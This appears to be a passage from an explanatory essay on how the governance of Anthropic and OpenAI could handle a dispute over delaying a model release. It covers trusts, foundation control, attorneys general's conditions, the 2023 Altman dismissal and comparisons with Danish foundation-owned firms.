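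The trustees can't order a delay, so they would first advise against the release. If the founders ignored that advice, the trustees would turn to the four directors they had elected, who could outvote the other three and instruct Dario Amodei to wait. But directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders, and they don't have to obey whoever elected them. If one of the four sided with the founders, the vote would go 4–3 for release.

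The trustees could then replace that director, but they would need to find someone willing to join during the dispute, and the model might be on sale by then. NDTV Profit stresses that the trust's authority works only through its choice of directors. That authority is therefore much better suited to slow disagreements, such as whether the company is neglecting safety research, than to a dispute over a release planned for next week.

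If the four directors held firm and Amodei refused to wait, they could dismiss him as chief executive. He would keep his board seat, because only a general vote could remove him and the founders control that vote. The founders could replace the other two directors they had elected, but the trust would keep its majority.

The founders might then try to weaken the trust. Under Delaware law, a board normally has to propose a change to a company's charter before shareholders can vote on it, and the trust's four directors could refuse. Changing the trust agreement might not require the board's approval, but the founders would still have to win over employees or other shareholders, who would see the share price falling. If most of the founders couldn't agree, the deciding votes would pass to Class A holders, who mostly bought their shares to make money.

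The Los Angeles Times calls this situation one of the "murkier aspects" of Anthropic's structure. Legally, the trust has a reasonable chance of getting its three months. The founders' best reply would probably be to threaten to leave and take much of the staff with them, which has little to do with share classes.

The two sides may never disagree this sharply, since the founders say they care about the same risks as the trustees. Some of the board's arrangements depend on that goodwill. The Standard reports that the trust's power makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which frees it from having an independent nominating committee. Anthropic uses this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee. A trust meant to be independent of management has thus made it easier for a founder to help choose directors. However, the trust elected both members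 of the board's safety and risk committee.

### How the OpenAI Foundation controls the company

The OpenAI Foundation also has a special share, called Class N (at Anthropic, Class N shares have no ordinary votes). The share lets the foundation choose the company's directors and gives it sole authority over "safety and security decisions". Bracy and Aguilar (2026) write in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation would keep these powers even if it sold all of its ordinary shares. They object that the company's articles of incorporation don't define safety and security decisions.

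The definition of a safety decision could matter a great deal. Stopping the release of a model that helps people make weapons clearly is one. It is less clear whether the foundation could forbid a companion chatbot that makes teenagers lonely, or refuse a contract with an army. OpenAI's managers could call either one an ordinary business decision and leave it to the company's board.

If the same dispute arose at OpenAI, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Carnegie Mellon computer scientist Zico Kolter, could order the three-month delay itself. It wouldn't need to replace any directors or dismiss Sam Altman first, so on paper it can act much faster than Anthropic's trust.

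If Altman objected, he could appeal to the foundation's full board. When OpenAI finished its reorganisation in October 2025, that board consisted of the company's directors, including Altman, plus Kolter. Almost everyone deciding whether to overrule the company would therefore also be running it.

Directors who sit on the boards of both the foundation and the company know more about the company's models than a separate group that receives a report every three months, and they can raise a concern before a release is days away. But they can also get used to the company's assumptions and grow reluctant to reverse a plan they approved. The overlap is most awkward when the foundation and the company are on opposite sides of a deal, as they were when the foundation gave up its claim on profits above the caps.

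OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that the company has some restraint, but it is a weak test of whether the committee could stop managers who wanted to go ahead.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed California's and Delaware's attorneys general not to oppose its reorganisation, because they enforce the law on charities in the states where the nonprofit operates and where it is incorporated. They let it proceed in October 2025 on several conditions:

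- The foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The safety committee can require precautions or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk rules would allow the model to go on sale.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and see its information.
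- Within a year, the foundation had to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI has to warn the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance.

California also obtained a promise that the company would stay in the state.

The condition on directors' duties is the most unusual. The directors of an ordinary PBC may decide that a large profit justifies a small risk to the public, but OpenAI's directors may not consider profit at all when deciding questions of safety. They can still consider how much good a model would do, so a director who wants to release one can usually find a benefit to justify it.

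Two foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board can speak more freely, but they can't outvote the rest. If the foundation had eight directors, the other six could sit on both boards.

Attorneys general can be powerful when they choose to act. In 2002 the charitable trust that controls Hershey decided to sell the chocolate company, partly because the trust had too much of its money in one company. Wrigley offered $12.5 billion. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, went to court to stop the sale, a judge blocked it temporarily, and the trustees abandoned it.

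But the trust existed to support a school for poor children, and the sale would have brought it a much better price for its shares. Fisher was running for governor, and the sale was extremely unpopular in the town where Hershey had its factories. He showed that a state official can overrule the people who control a company for a charity, but he may not have been protecting the charity's purpose. A future attorney general of California might similarly care more about keeping OpenAI's jobs in the state than about the safety of its models.

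The officials who set the conditions could also relax them. Fortune's article on legal research into OpenAI's and Anthropic's structures quotes a prediction that OpenAI may ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement if its structure makes an IPO difficult. This is plausible because OpenAI got part of what it wanted the last time it asked for a more conventional structure.

### The coalition that went to the SEC

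Bracy and Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic organisations. In a 2026 letter, the coalition asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share sales, to make OpenAI disclose each of its governance risks and what each might cost investors. It also asked the SEC to delay the IPO or attach conditions to it until OpenAI had done so.

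The coalition wants investors to know, for instance, that the foundation could block a profitable product and that its directors must put the charitable mission before the share price. California's attorney general confirmed to the coalition that he was still investigating OpenAI.

The SEC exists to protect investors, so it can require OpenAI to describe the foundation's powers but can't make the foundation use them. Disclosure might still help the mission a little, because shareholders who had read a clear warning before they bought would have a weaker case if they sued over a delayed model. But they might also pay less for the shares, and a large enough discount would give OpenAI a reason to ask for weaker conditions. Bracy and Aguilar argue that the SEC was moving toward less disclosure, because it had proposed lighter rules for highly valued IPOs.

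### What happened in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board has used its power to dismiss a chief executive only once, on Friday 17 November 2023. The board had six members at the time: the chief executive, Sam Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the board.

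OpenAI's board had the right to dismiss Sam Altman. The nonprofit controlled the for-profit company, and a majority of the nonprofit's directors could replace the chief executive without outside approval. Employees and investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events and concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his dismissal.

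Employees' shares made the board's decision to fire Altman very hard to sustain. OpenAI was preparing a sale that would let staff sell shares at a valuation of $86 billion, about three times what the company had been worth early in 2023. If OpenAI collapsed, the sale would too, and the shares might become nearly worthless. Still, many employees may have backed Altman mainly because they trusted him more than the board.

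On Monday 20 November Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. The letter said Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who wanted one. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier, also signed it.

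Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving for OpenAI's staff. California law voids nearly all agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and Microsoft had the computing power and the rights to much of OpenAI's technology. If the staff had left, the board would have kept legal control of a nearly empty company while its former employees built the same systems at Microsoft, where no nonprofit could stop them. The directors could still have preferred this to having Altman in charge. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission.

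The board gave way, although no court had overruled it and nobody had outvoted it. By the following Wednesday Altman was chief executive again, and Sutskever, McCauley and Toner had agreed to leave the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

This is strong evidence that a board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive can give it very little power when employees side with him and another company is willing to hire them all. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a dispute over safety, because the directors did not accuse Altman of releasing a dangerous model and they explained their decision badly. Employees might react differently to a board that published alarming test results and asked for three months to deal with them, especially if it wasn't trying to dismiss anyone.

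The financial pressure would be much greater now. OpenAI's valuation in November 2026 was more than 14 times the $86 billion at stake in 2023. At Anthropic, a trust that fought all seven founders would be opposing the people who hired much of the staff. Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing power, both have AI teams that could hire anyone who left. A board in this position would need a replacement chief executive whom the staff would accept, and evidence it could show them on the first day. An advance promise from the company's suppliers not to hire its staff during a dispute would also help, but it could break competition law.

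### What shareholders of a PBC can enforce

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware public benefit corporations, so only their stockholders can sue over how the directors balance profit against the public purpose. Under the statute's explicit terms, directors owe no duty to members of the public based on the public's interest in the company's purpose.

If Anthropic released a model too early and criminals used it to shut down a hospital, the hospital could sue the company for negligence, as it could any other company. It couldn't sue the directors for failing to balance profit against the public good, even though it was the kind of outsider they were supposed to consider. A pension fund with enough Anthropic shares could bring that case, but the fund might have made money from the early release.

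A stockholder who sued would find it hard to win. Directors are safe if they informed themselves, had no personal conflict of interest, and made a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgment could approve. A board that spent an afternoon discussing the hospital's risks would probably pass. Courts have decided very few cases of this kind, so nobody knows how they would treat a company whose product might endanger millions of people.

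The same discretion protects directors who put safety first. If the trust's four directors delayed a model and the share price fell by a tenth, angry shareholders would face the same difficult test. PBC law therefore lets a board give up profit for its mission but does little to force an unwilling board to do so.

A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has pursued its purpose. Unless its charter requires more, it doesn't have to publish the report or hire anyone to check it.

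A company can also stop being a PBC. Delaware once required two thirds of the shares to approve this, but since 2020 a simple majority has been enough unless the charter requires more. The board has to propose the change first. At Anthropic, the founders have enough votes to approve it, but the trust's directors could refuse to propose it. At OpenAI, the foundation could appoint directors who would refuse, and the attorneys general would expect advance notice. In both cases the special share protects the public purpose better than PBC law does.

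### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large businesses in northern Europe for more than a century. The Novo Nordisk Foundation owns about 28% of the drug company Novo Nordisk but has about 77% of the votes. The Carlsberg Foundation has a similar share of the votes at the brewer Carlsberg, with about 30% of the equity. In Germany, a charitable foundation owns more than 90% of the engineering company Bosch but has no votes, and a separate trust with almost no economic stake has most of the votes. That trust resembles Anthropic's, although it has a majority of the shareholder vote as well as influence over the board.

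American examples are rare, partly because tax law has generally prevented private foundations from owning more than 20% of a business since 1969. Most of the evidence comes from Denmark.

Steen Thomsen's *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (1996) compared the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, and found that foundation-owned companies performed at least as well as those with family owners or dispersed shareholders. Economists might expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody at the foundation gets rich if the company prospers, and no outsider can buy control and replace lazy managers.

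Thomsen and three colleagues returned to the question with newer Danish data in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018). They found that foundation-owned companies survived longer than others, changed their managers less often and borrowed less. These companies also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour covering finance, investment and employment.

These studies can't show that foundation ownership caused the good results. A founder usually gives a foundation a business that has already done well, and such a business would probably have survived longer than average under any owner. Low debt also helps a company survive, whoever owns it. The evidence is still enough to show that a company can survive when its controlling owner isn't trying to get rich.

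*Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership* (2013), by Henry Hansmann and Thomsen, is directly relevant to OpenAI's overlapping boards. It examined 113 Danish companies owned by foundations between 2003 and 2008, and measured how separate each foundation's board was from the company's management, for example by whether the same people served on both boards. Companies performed better financially when their foundations were more distant. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that more distant directors behave more like an owner judging the managers' work. Better-run foundations might also have chosen to keep their distance, so the overlap may not have caused the weaker performance. But if overlapping boards make a foundation worse at noticing poor financial results, they probably don't help it notice when the company neglects its mission.

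All of these studies measure business success, so they are weak evidence of whether a foundation will sacrifice profit. Most foundations rarely have to. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's purposes, for example, include providing a stable basis for the company's business and supporting science and humanitarian work, and a more profitable company helps with both.

The foundation showed in 2025 that it could use its votes. Novo Nordisk had lost ground to the American company Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, and its share price had fallen sharply. The foundation and the board disagreed over how quickly to renew the board. Within weeks, the company's chair and six other directors had left, and the foundation's own chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, had taken over. But the foundation was asking for better commercial results, which employees and other shareholders also wanted, whereas OpenAI's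 board in 2023 was asking its own employees and investors to accept a loss.

### Why those founders could afford to give up control

J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876, when his brewery was almost 30 years old and already profitable. The foundation became its owner after his death in 1887. The brewery could build new cellars with the money it made from beer, so the foundation didn't need to persuade investors to pay for an expensive product that might never work.

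Novo Nordisk also pays for most of its growth from its profits. In 2024 it spent about 47 billion kroner ($7 billion) on factories and equipment, a very large sum for a drug company, and made a net profit of about 101 billion kroner ($15 billion). OpenAI still depends on outside money. Anthropic is closer to funding itself as Novo Nordisk does, but only while its revenue keeps growing.

A company that can fund itself doesn't need investors to accept its owner. The Danish companies' low debt may therefore be part of the reason their foundations have kept control for so long. A frontier lab that has to sell shares every year gives investors a chance to ask for changes each time, as OpenAI's investors did in 2024 and 2025.

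Carlsberg is an example of a foundation-owned company that needed a lot of money. For most of its history, the foundation's charter required it to own at least 51% of the brewery. This limited how many shares Carlsberg could issue, because the foundation would have had to buy about half of them. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it had to own only a quarter of the equity, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. The next year Carlsberg sold about 30 billion kroner of new shares (roughly $6 billion at the time) to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

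The Carlsberg Foundation gave up part of its claim on future profits and kept control, much as OpenAI's foundation did in 2025. But Carlsberg was buying breweries that already made money, and its investors had little reason to worry that the foundation would stop it from selling beer.
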